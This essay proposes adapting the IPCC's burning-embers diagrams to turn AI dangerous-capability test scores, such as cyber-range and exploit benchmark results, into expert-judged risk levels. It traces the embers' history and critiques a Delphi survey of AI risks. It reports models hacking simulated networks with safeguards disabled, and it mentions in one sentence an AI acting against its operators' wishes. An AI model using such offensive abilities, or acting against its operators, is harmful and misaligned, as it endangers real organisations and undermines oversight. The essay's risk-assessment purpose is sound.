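# Turning Dangerous-Capability Test Scores into Levels of Risk: The Burning-Embers Method from Climate Assessment

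## Why a test score is not a level of risk

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and a few government institutes, test those systems for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests produce scores, but people who must decide whether to release a system, or how much to spend on protecting a hospital's computers, need an estimate of the harm to expect. Climate science had a similar problem. Researchers could measure and project degrees of warming, but governments wanted to know how bad each further degree would be. Since 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has addressed this problem by having experts judge levels of risk and draw them as coloured columns known as burning embers.

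A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests abilities that could cause serious harm. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. British and American government testers used ExploitBench in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that a higher success rate means greater cyber capability, but that explanation makes no claim about greater damage.

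### What one score leaves open

Other evaluations set a single large task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for AI systems to attack. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the small company network it used in April 2026, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

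That is a strong result about ability, but it leaves much about harm unknown. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense for measuring ability, but the public gets the version with safeguards on. No security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The April test had a similar limit. The Decoder reported that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test could not show how the model would fare against a well-protected target. Because the company was simulated, an attack also could not harm patients or disrupt payroll. Judging the risk would take other evidence about how many real organisations run networks like Zero Energy, how many people would spend $50 to attack one, and how much damage a break-in would do them.

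Because of this missing information, a high score can overstate the harm that follows, but a low score can also hide a danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. A success proves that the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to bring it out. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one kind in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

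### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC distinguishes between a dangerous thing and the harm it does. Its guidance for authors, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), defines risk as the potential for harm to human or ecological systems. It attributes the risks of a changing climate to three elements acting together. The hazard is the potential source of harm, such as a heatwave or, for AI, a system that can find software flaws. Exposure is the presence of people, property or systems where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard can harm them, which depends partly on how well they can defend themselves or adapt.

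Risk in this sense is always risk to something people value. A valued system is something people want to protect and for which experts judge the risk, such as coral reefs, hospital care or public health. According to the guidance, people differ in what they value, so the same event can count as a grave loss for one group and a minor one for another.

Suppose 150 millimetres of rain falls in a day. On an empty plain, the water drains away and causes no losses. In a city with homes on low ground and blocked drains, the same rain can kill people. A neighbouring city of the same size with clear drains, embankments and a flood warning system would suffer less harm. Because the harm depends on more than the rainfall, Reisinger and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write that climate change increases "flood risk" if they have looked only at the frequency or size of floods. Damage can fall while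 floods become more frequent if people move out of the way or build better defences, and river management has lowered flood risk in many parts of the world.

An AI system with a perfect score on a hacking test can pose different levels of risk to two groups of hospitals. If one group installs patches, the updates that close security flaws, within a day or two of their release and the other takes several months, an attacker using the system will find many flaws in the second group that are already closed in the first. Hospitals can also differ in exposure. If a hospital keeps its patient records on machines with no outside connection, an attacker on the internet has less within reach.

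Whether something is a hazard depends on whom it affects. The IPCC guidance uses a neutral term, "climatic impact driver", for weather that may hurt some and help others. The ability to find software flaws is similar, since a hospital's own engineers can use it to find flaws before attackers do. Attacks are harder to assess than weather in one respect, because attackers look for the weakest target and move on when it improves its defences. A change in vulnerability in one place can therefore alter the hazard in another.

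Assessing harm from AI also requires a comparison with what people could do without it, because criminals broke into hospital networks long before AI could help them. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the difference between an attacker's chance of success with a language model and without one. Similarly, the IPCC generally assesses the additional risk from climate change and excludes other threats to a reef or a harvest, such as pollution.

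The result depends on the baseline used for comparison. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) looks for abilities that would significantly help someone cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing against ordinary tools such as internet search. It warns against including every available AI model in the baseline, because some are themselves dangerous, and each new model could then look acceptable by being only slightly more dangerous than the last.

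### The steps between a score and a harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a compact formula from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues. In slightly plainer words:

P(harmful scenario) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

A dangerous-capability evaluation bears mainly on the first factor. The other two cover at least five separate matters.

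The risk from a model depends first on who has access to it. A company can keep a model to itself, sell it with safeguards, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Restricting access delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, though perhaps not for long. AISI found that recent models with public weights match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

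Then somebody has to want to cause harm, and to try. The number of such people and the frequency of their attempts are facts about criminals, states and their motives, on which a hacking test throws no light. (If the worry is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, the system's own behaviour takes the place of a human motive, and a test of ability is silent on that too.)

The risk also depends on which steps of an attack the AI helps with. A criminal who wants to extort money from a large company may need to trick an employee, install malicious software, spread through the network and then steal or lock up the data. The AI can change the outcome a great deal by helping with the step that used to stop most attackers, but not by helping with one that was already easy. An ability that looks harmless by itself may also become dangerous when someone combines it with another.

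Defences can block an attack at each of these steps: the AI company's safeguards, quick software patching, staff who notice an intruder, and backups that make a ransom demand pointless. The resulting loss, in money, lives or days of cancelled operations, depends far more on the target than on the tool.

For cyberattacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues turn these factors into quantities they can multiply: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through all its steps, and the damage from each success. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works for the two groups of hospitals. In both cases, 20 criminal groups use the same AI system and make 10 attempts each in a year.

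| | Quick patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success without the AI system | 0.8% | 4% |
| Chance of success with it | 1% | 10% |
| Loss from each success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss without the AI system | $8 million | $40 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $10 million | $100 million |
| Increase due to the AI system | $2 million | $60 million |

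The increase is thirty times larger in the second column, although the score is the same. Even this comparison is simplified, because it holds the number of attempts fixed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can also let each group attack more often and bring in people who previously lacked the skill. A benchmark score would not measure how many such people there are.

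### Where AI risk modellers agree

Researchers who build risk models for AI have made the same argument. In March 2025 Murray, Papadatos and colleagues called capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". In December 2025 Murray, Barrett and colleagues objected that AI companies' safety frameworks (the documents that set out their precautions) fix thresholds for capabilities, which "are only the source of risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for how it tracked risk and advised it to watch other indicators besides capability. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". They consider benchmarks most useful for finding out whether an ability exists, and poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

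Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote all three risk-modelling papers, so the papers are not independent of one another. But developers' own practice supports much of the papers' argument. Google DeepMind's document puts threat modelling, which means working out how an ability could plausibly lead to harm, before testing, because testers need it to know which abilities are worth measuring.

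The scores are still useful. If access, motives and defences stay roughly as they are, a more capable system means more risk, and over a few weeks that assumption may be good enough to act on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acted on it in December 2026. Its paper *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Improving resilience reduces vulnerability, the part of the risk that an organisation can do most about. The score was enough to justify a warning, but not to work out how much danger a particular hospital was in.

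Waiting for records of actual harm would resolve more of the uncertainty, but waiting has its own risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. In the meantime, someone has to judge the risk from incomplete evidence, as IPCC authors do when they draw an ember.

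### What a burning-embers diagram looks like

The best-known burning-embers diagram has global warming on its vertical axis, from 0 to 5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Its five columns represent the IPCC's "reasons for concern", which are broad categories of climate risk: unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the disintegration of ice sheets. Each column, or ember, is white at the bottom, where experts detect no impact they can attribute to climate change. Higher up it turns yellow for moderate risk, then red for high risk, then purple for very high risk. The colours blend into one another because the experts judge a range of temperatures, called a transition, over which risk passes from one level to the next. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Climate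 change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the experts also rate their confidence in each transition, which is high when the evidence is robust and the experts agree. A horizontal line at 1.09 °C, the warming to date in the IPCC's latest full assessment, separates observed impacts from projected ones.

For AI, a measure of capability would replace temperature, and the columns might stand for hospital care, public health or the electricity supply. It is an open question whether experts can judge AI risk level by level along such a scale, as they do with temperature. The climate diagrams help keep hazard and vulnerability apart by stating how much adaptation they assume. The IPCC notes next to the five columns that they assume little or no adaptation, and for some risks to human health it draws separate columns for different degrees of adaptation. A column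 for hospital care would need a similar note about patching and backups, since the same level of capability could be rated yellow under one assumption and red under another.

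## How climate assessment moved from temperature to judged risk

The burning embers grew out of a treaty that did not define "dangerous". In Article 2 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed in 1992 to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system. Scientists could not settle the word's meaning alone, because projections were uncertain and the same warming would hurt some regions and industries far more than others. Even perfect projections would not have settled it, because people value different things.

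A few researchers had already proposed a limit. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) traces the embers back to a "traffic light" chart that Frank Rijsberman, Rob Swart and Pier Vellinga developed in 1990 and 1991. The chart changed from green to amber at 1 °C above the pre-industrial temperature and to red at 2 °C. Vellinga and Swart urged governments to aim for green and at least avoid red. The chart thus combined a judgement about damage with an instruction about policy. The IPCC could not do the same, because its governments want it to inform policy without prescribing any.

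### Five columns instead of one threshold

The IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001) related warming to Article 2 in chapter 19 of its impacts volume. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a history by researchers who had worked on IPCC reports, describes how the chapter's team of physical, biological and social scientists concluded that no single measure could capture the harms. Global economic losses were one reason to worry, but so were the number of people at risk and the damage to ecosystems, which are both hard to convert into money.

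An early draft still drew one common threshold of harm across all its categories. It had three of them, which the authors called "lines of evidence". They later added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, gave each category its own transitions, and renamed the set "reasons for concern":

1. Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and indigenous communities.
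2. Extreme weather events, such as floods, droughts and tropical storms.
3. Distribution of impacts, meaning how unevenly the harm falls, with developing countries especially vulnerable.
4. Global aggregate impacts, the total damage worldwide, including losses that have no market price.
5. Large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet or a shutdown of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north.

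The categories overlap. A cyclone that ruins a poor country's harvest belongs under the second, third and fourth, so adding up the columns would count it three times.

The authors placed the colours by reading the published studies, relating them to global average temperature, and arguing at their meetings until they agreed. They followed no systematic procedure and kept no systematic record of their reasons. There were few studies, and one of the scientists later showed an interviewer areas of the diagram with only a few data points or none.

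The geographer Martin Mahony interviewed 13 scientists involved in the diagram for his doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia. Early versions ran from green through yellow to red, like a traffic light. The team dropped green because many people took it to mean "no risk", which the authors did not believe. One author also found it ugly. White replaced green and stood for effects that were roughly neutral or small in either direction. Yellow stood for harm to some systems, and red for more widespread or more severe harm.

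For a while the column for total damage also had a blue patch at the bottom, because some economic studies found that a degree or two of warming would bring net gains. Others, including a prominent one by the economist William Nordhaus, found losses from the start, and the team removed the blue. About ten years later, an economist in the group recalled that these arguments had ended more from fatigue than agreement. In this account, the team made the columns a bit redder than it had settled on because everyone was exhausted and expected nobody to take the figure seriously. This is only one person's memory, but it is a reason not to read the 2001 colours to the nearest half degree.

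The 2001 IPCC team blurred the boundaries between colours on purpose, since it could not defend a claim that 1.9 °C was fine and 2.1 °C was not. In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider marked the temperature at which each column turned red, treated the marks as the IPCC authors' consensus on where danger begins, and calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous warming from about 45% to near zero. Mahony and Hulme describe the 2004 paper as turning back into points what the 2001 team had blurred. The calculation may be sound, but its percentages depend on where the 2001 team placed the colours.

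Governments had criticized the 2001 draft for opposite reasons. American reviewers called the evidence on impacts very speculative and did not want the chapter to imply that this evidence was good enough to guide policy. A German reviewer thought the diagram was too mild, because corals were already bleaching and glaciers were already shrinking. The reviewer also objected that a black-and-white copy would suggest that serious effects began only at 2 or 3 °C. The diagram went into the report's Summary for Policymakers, the short document that governments approve line by line, and became one of the best-known images in climate science.

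### The dispute of 2007

Nineteen authors wrote chapter 19 of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007), and only two of them had worked on the chapter in 2001. The team drew up seven criteria for deciding which impacts mattered most, including an impact's size, its timing, whether it could be reversed and how far people could adapt. They applied six and left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers.

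The new authors updated the text on all five reasons for concern, but the draft they sent to governments still had the 2001 diagram. Australia's reviewers suggested a new one. According to Mahony, a small group of American authors then decided over dinner to propose an updated diagram. It was too late to add it to the chapter, so they offered it for the Summary for Policymakers.

One US government reviewer had already objected that the chapter strayed into "normative policy judgements" and wrote that the IPCC should delete it unless the authors substantially rewrote it. The authors replied that they had taken care to keep scientific and value judgements apart, and that their instructions required them to address Article 2. Finland and China, by contrast, both praised a draft sentence acknowledging that science alone could not define dangerous interference.

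Governments and authors met in Brussels in April 2007 to approve the summary. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), a reporters' account of the meeting, Germany, Austria and Spain asked for the diagram. Switzerland found it too vague. Italy wanted it because policymakers knew it from 2001. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested moving it to the Synthesis Report, due later that year. Spain objected that the two documents had different readers. The next day, participants agreed to leave it out. A figure on ecosystems elsewhere in the impacts volume still used ember-style colours, but neither chapter 19 nor the summary had an updated diagram.

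Schneider, who had coordinated the chapter, blamed four governments that depended on fossil fuels, the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which he said had accepted the text but refused the figure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record China, Russia or Saudi Arabia speaking against the diagram, but it covers the matter in one paragraph and may have left much out. In a separate dispute, it does record China and Saudi Arabia objecting to the authors' "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting natural systems, and the approved sentence has no confidence level. Schneider's account is therefore plausible, though he was on the losing side of the dispute over the figure.

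There were also more practical reasons. Delegates could object on procedural grounds to a figure that did not appear in the underlying chapter. Time was short, and the session closed 19 hours late. Mahony and Hulme add that some of the working group's own leaders disliked the framing.

*Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony 2015) looks beyond economic interests and argues that ideas of objectivity differ between political cultures. It contrasts an American preference for numbers, with value judgements kept separate, with a German tradition of precaution that takes early signs of harm seriously. This contrast fits the written reviews from the two countries well. It explains the Brussels meeting less well, because the alleged opponents there included China, whose reviewers had praised the authors for admitting that values were involved.

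Schneider defended the update by pointing out that the 2001 diagram had also been a judgement and that governments had approved it, so rejecting the new one as "too much of a judgement" made no sense. Smith, Schneider and colleagues eventually published the new diagram in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *Assessing dangerous climate change* (2009). They argued that the judgements behind it had passed three rounds of IPCC review and that governments had approved them in the text of the summary.

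Both points are good answers to the charge of bias, and they suggest that governments objected because a coloured column is harder to ignore than a paragraph, rather than because it relied on judgement. But neither explains how the authors got from the studies to a particular temperature. Reviewers at *Nature* and *Science*, which rejected the paper before the *Proceedings* accepted it, had also complained that it was subjective and that they could not trace its decisions. An AI company faced with a red column could make the same complaint, whatever its motives, and experts who had kept no record of their reasoning would struggle to answer it.

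### What the 2014 report added

The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) partly addressed that complaint. It adopted the framework of hazard, exposure and vulnerability from a 2012 IPCC report on extreme events. Earlier assessments had accounted for exposure and vulnerability only as far as the underlying studies did. This was still largely true in 2014, because too few studies compared, say, a well-defended coast with a neglected one at the same temperature. The report recommended that future embers vary with exposure, vulnerability and adaptation as well as with warming.

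They also gave the columns a traceable source of evidence. The chapter 19 team first placed the transitions based on its own reading. Meanwhile, authors throughout the impacts volume named 102 "key risks" in their fields, meaning risks that could become severe and to which people or ecosystems had limited ability to adapt. The chapter 19 team grouped these into eight broad categories, worked out which reasons for concern each category was relevant to, and then confirmed or revised its first judgements. The team still made the final decision by consensus, but a reader who doubted a column could now look up the risks behind it and judge whether they justified the colour.

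The 2014 report and a follow-up journal paper in 2017 also added confidence levels. Confidence was high in the temperatures at which threatened systems and extreme weather passed from undetectable to moderate risk, partly because a growing body of research had linked observed damage to climate change. It was only medium for large-scale singular events, because nobody could predict with much precision when the ice sheets would be lost.

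The 2014 report added purple at the top of the scale for very high risk, where harm may be irreversible and adaptation reaches its limits. It also tightened the definition of white, at the bottom, to cover everything up to the point where experts could both detect an impact and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. The new definition moved at least one of the transitions between colors.

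### From global columns to particular risks

Until 2014, nearly all embers represented the five global categories. That year's Synthesis Report included embers for specific risks, and others that used sea-level rise or carbon dioxide concentration instead of temperature. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming added columns for individual sectors and published the numbers behind its colours, which readers of earlier reports had to estimate from the picture. In 2019, a report on land compared the same risks under different social and economic futures and used a formal procedure for questioning experts. Another 2019 report, on oceans and ice, showed the risk from rising seas twice, once with modest protective measures and once with the most that people could plausibly do, including moving away from the coast.

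The Sixth Assessment Report (2022) updated the five columns. Its summary for policymakers placed the transition to very high risk for unique and threatened systems between 1.2 and 2.0 °C above the 1850–1900 average, with high confidence, and for extreme weather between 1.8 and 2.5 °C, with medium confidence. The first range starts about 0.1 °C above the report's estimate of present warming. All five reasons for concern reached very high risk somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5 °C.

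By then there were so many columns that it was hard to see what they showed together. Marbaix and colleagues collected every ember since 2001 in one database and found that almost 90% of them came from the Sixth Assessment cycle, which includes the special reports of 2018 and 2019. Each entry describes the risk and gives the temperatures at which each transition begins and ends, with a midpoint and a confidence level where the experts supplied them. Some entries also state the adaptation assumed and the reasons for each transition. For the oldest diagrams, the researchers had to measure the colours on the page. They think this introduced errors of about 0.1 °C, which is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty.

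Leaving out the cases that assume a lot of adaptation, they found that half of the assessed risks pass from moderate to high between 1.5 °C and somewhere from 2 to 2.3 °C. That agrees with the IPCC's separate judgements on the five reasons for concern, which is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the same community of experts made both sets of judgements, largely from the same literature. The finding also doesn't extend to half of all climate risks, because the regional embers cover only about half the world.

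For the Seventh Assessment, Marbaix and colleagues want authors to record the reasons for each transition as they make it, cover the missing regions and always state the level of adaptation or vulnerability. They also suggest embers for the risks that come from responses to climate change. Any new global columns are some way off. Work on the Seventh Assessment was just beginning in February 2026, and a report can take three to four years, according to a background paper for the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), which was written for participants and not endorsed by the IPCC. The workshop's organisers, including Zommers, wanted advice on how IPCC authors might use systematic reviews and AI tools, so authors may gather evidence for the next embers differently.

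### Why the colours moved

Between 2001 and 2018, most of the transitions moved to lower temperatures, some of them much lower. Zommers and colleagues redrew the successive diagrams with the same colours and starting temperature to compare them.

| Transition | How it moved | Reasons that Zommers and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, average midpoint | From 2.85 °C in 2001 to 1.5 °C in the update based on the 2007 report | More evidence on extreme weather; better knowledge of which regions are most vulnerable, especially in Africa |
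| High risk of large-scale singular events | From about 5.5 °C in 2001 to below 2 °C in 2018 | New findings on ice sheets and ocean circulation |
| Risk levels for extreme weather | To slightly higher temperatures between the 2007 and 2014 reports | Clearer criteria, including the need to attribute impacts to climate change; more precise temperatures |
| Moderate and high risk for unique and threatened systems | Fairly stable over several reports | New studies mainly raised confidence |

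The two largest shifts may be measured from different baselines. The 5.5 °C figure is warming since pre-industrial times. The averages in the first row, which come from an earlier comparison, seem to count from 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C. Mahony reports that an estimate of "dangerous" warming derived from the 2001 columns was about 1.5 °C above the European Union's limit of 2 °C since pre-industrial times, which makes 3.5 °C, close to 2.85 plus 0.6. If the averages do count from 1990, they fell from roughly 3.5 °C to 2.1 °C above pre-industrial levels. The size of the fall is the same, but it would then be misleading to compare the 1.5 °C in the table directly with a temperature target measured from pre-industrial times.

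An average can also obscure which columns changed. A drop of 3 °C in one column lowers the five-column average by 0.6 °C even if the other four don't change.

The Potsdam Institute announced the 2009 update under the title *Risks of global warming have been underestimated*, which suggests that the earlier experts had been too optimistic and better science corrected them. The assessment may also have changed because the wording was different or different people were judging the risks.

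Changes in the wording of the risk levels explain little of the fall in the average. The main rewrite came in 2014, after the average had already dropped. Its effect is easiest to see in extreme weather, where it raised the transition temperatures because a flood now counted only if it showed a detectable human influence. The new wording may have had the opposite effect for ice sheets. From 2014, a risk could qualify as high on a single criterion, such as the size of the consequences, which may have helped an unlikely event with enormous consequences turn red at a lower temperature.

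The change of authors is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seventeen of the 2007 chapter's nineteen authors were new, so it could easily have reflected different temperaments as well as different evidence. But there was more continuity among the people who worked on the diagram. Some of the Americans who proposed the update had worked on the original, and Joel Smith was first author of both the 2001 chapter and the 2009 paper. If the exhausted team of 2001 really did make its columns redder than it had agreed, its considered view was milder than the one it published, and opinion then changed more than the diagrams suggest.

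The case that new science changed the ratings is strongest for large-scale singular events, where a reader can trace how findings changed the colours. By 2014 researchers had evidence that ice sheets shrank substantially during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than in preindustrial times. That made it hard to keep placing high risk at 5.5 °C. Later observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was already becoming unstable, and the 2018 assessors also considered signs that the Atlantic circulation was slowing. The ratings still depended on judgement. The 2014 assessors thought people could adapt to the rising sea if the ice took a thousand years or so to melt, but physical evidence cannot settle how much that should lower the risk rating.

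The columns also moved by different amounts, and not always in the same direction. The column for unique and threatened systems barely moved, while the one for large-scale events fell by more than 3 °C, and the evidence on ice had changed a great deal between the assessments. If the authors had just become more pessimistic, or had loosened their idea of "high", all the columns should have fallen together. This suggests that new evidence contributed to the changes, but doesn't prove it, because individual authors can influence particular columns. For example, the 2001 team included large-scale events largely because one member worked on tipping points.

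Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science and a broader literature explain most of the differences, though they note that a full account of the causes was beyond their paper. Several of them had helped to make the embers, and Anand Patwardhan was also an author of the 2009 update, so they were partly assessing their own work. Their conclusion still looks right for large-scale events. For the fall in the average, it is likely but much less certain, because the 2001 starting point was so imprecise. To test it properly, today's experts would place the colours using today's definitions but only the studies available in 2001. Marbaix and colleagues found that the details of the original reasoning behind some embers cannot be recovered unless somebody kept records of the experts' discussions beyond what the IPCC published.

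## Choosing what is at risk and the scale to judge it on

Before experts can colour an ember for AI, someone has to choose what the column represents and what its vertical scale measures. The IPCC could draw on a literature about impacts, and it had temperature as a scale. AI offers several candidates for both choices, and a poor choice can make the colours meaningless however good the experts are.

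### Kinds of threat or valued systems

A column could stand for a kind of threat, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, or for a valued system, such as public health, essential services, household savings or elections. Most of the evidence about AI is sorted by threat, because testers look for particular abilities. But most people who would use the diagram have a system to protect. A health minister, for example, has to keep hospitals open whether the danger is a hacked network or an engineered virus.

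*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks, sorted mainly by threat. The risks came from an MIT catalogue that had condensed 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

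For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that has no monetary value, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore fit no level. After a pilot, the researchers had raised the lower limit for catastrophic harm from $10 billion, because some risks already cost more than that each year, but they didn't raise the upper limit for severe harm to match.

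The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and organisations carry on as they are. "Dangerous capabilities" came highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and the centralisation of power at 18%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

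There are reasons to think these high numbers are too high. The experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and they rated the dangers in their own fields. Forecasters with good track records usually give lower probabilities for extreme events. Estimates for 2030 in forecasting tournaments ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, although these were for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths. "Catastrophic" also covers harms of very different severity. A $100 billion loss is far easier to reach than a million deaths, and an expert who thought mainly about money could give 10% without expecting anyone to die. Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together, because the risks overlap, as the climate columns do.

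The overlaps matter for the choice of columns. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A more serious problem with using "dangerous capabilities" as an ember is that the column and the scale beside it would measure the same thing. "Competitive dynamics", another of the five risks with the highest average severity, harms no one directly, but it might lead companies to release unsafe systems.

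Organizing the assessment by valued systems avoids most of this, since a hospital closure is counted once, whatever caused it. The study contains some evidence arranged this way. Experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. But the definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* show that the sectors don't match what most people would want to protect.

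| Possible column | Risks in the study that could harm it | Nearest sector in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | Weapons and cyberattacks; false information | Split between health care and public administration |
| Essential services | Weapons and cyberattacks | Utilities share a sector with shops and transport |
| Household savings | Fraud and scams; inequality and unemployment | Finance covers banks and insurers but not their customers |
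| Elections | Disinformation; loss of a shared reality | None, though public administration includes elected offices |

The study's ten areas of harm, which include physical harm, infrastructure, financial loss and democratic norms, come closer. But each expert gave one set of probabilities for all ten together, so the results can't separate the risk to democratic norms from the risk of financial loss. The results also omit any harm that isn't on the list, such as harm to AI systems. The researchers did ask about AI welfare, but left the answers out of the figures because they were too inconsistent.

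The climate columns mix the two approaches, since coral reefs are something to protect and extreme weather is a hazard. A workable arrangement for AI would give each valued system a column and list under it the threats that experts considered, much as the IPCC linked its columns to particular key risks in 2014. Readers could then see whether the public health rating includes engineered viruses or only cyberattacks on hospitals.

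### Why the Delphi ratings cannot become an ember

An ember shows how risk rises with capability. The Delphi experts instead judged what would happen by a certain date, and each had to guess privately how capable AI would be by then. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only very advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Then:

P(catastrophe by 2030) = P(very advanced AI by 2030) × P(catastrophe, if AI is very advanced)

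An expert who thinks such systems are 80% likely, with a 25% chance of catastrophe if they arrive, answers 20%. A colleague who puts the two figures at 40% and 50% also answers 20%. The first expects AI to advance faster and the world to cope better than the second does, so they would draw quite different embers, but their answers in the study are the same.

Those answers also cover a very wide range of capability. On the research group Epoch AI's index, the best public models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five years at that rate is 70 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the highest-scoring model of summer 2026. Averaging over that range is like asking how much damage climate change would do at some temperature between today's and a much higher one. To get an ember, the researchers would have to repeat the questions at several stated levels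 of capability.

### What made temperature a good scale

According to Zommers and colleagues, the IPCC settled on global average temperature in 2001 because it could relate temperature both to the published studies of impacts and to the concentration of greenhouse gases. The scale therefore connected the damage with something governments could try to control.

Neither connection is well established for AI. Hardly anyone has measured damage to hospitals or elections at successive levels of AI capability. The nearest thing to greenhouse gases is the computing power that developers use to train a model. Governments could limit it, but its relation to capability keeps changing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that each year developers need about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. An ability that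 cost $100 million in computing to produce one year would cost under $3 million two years later, even if the price of computing stayed the same. A cap on training compute that initially kept the ability out of reach would soon stop doing so.

Temperature had a weakness as a scale for judging risk, and a scale for AI would share it. To place the colours, IPCC authors combined studies in which the world reached the same temperature at different dates, so the diagram could not show how fast the warming came. Speed matters because people who have longer to prepare can adapt more and suffer less. The 2007 report partly fixed this with a figure that showed ecosystems under two different warming paths.

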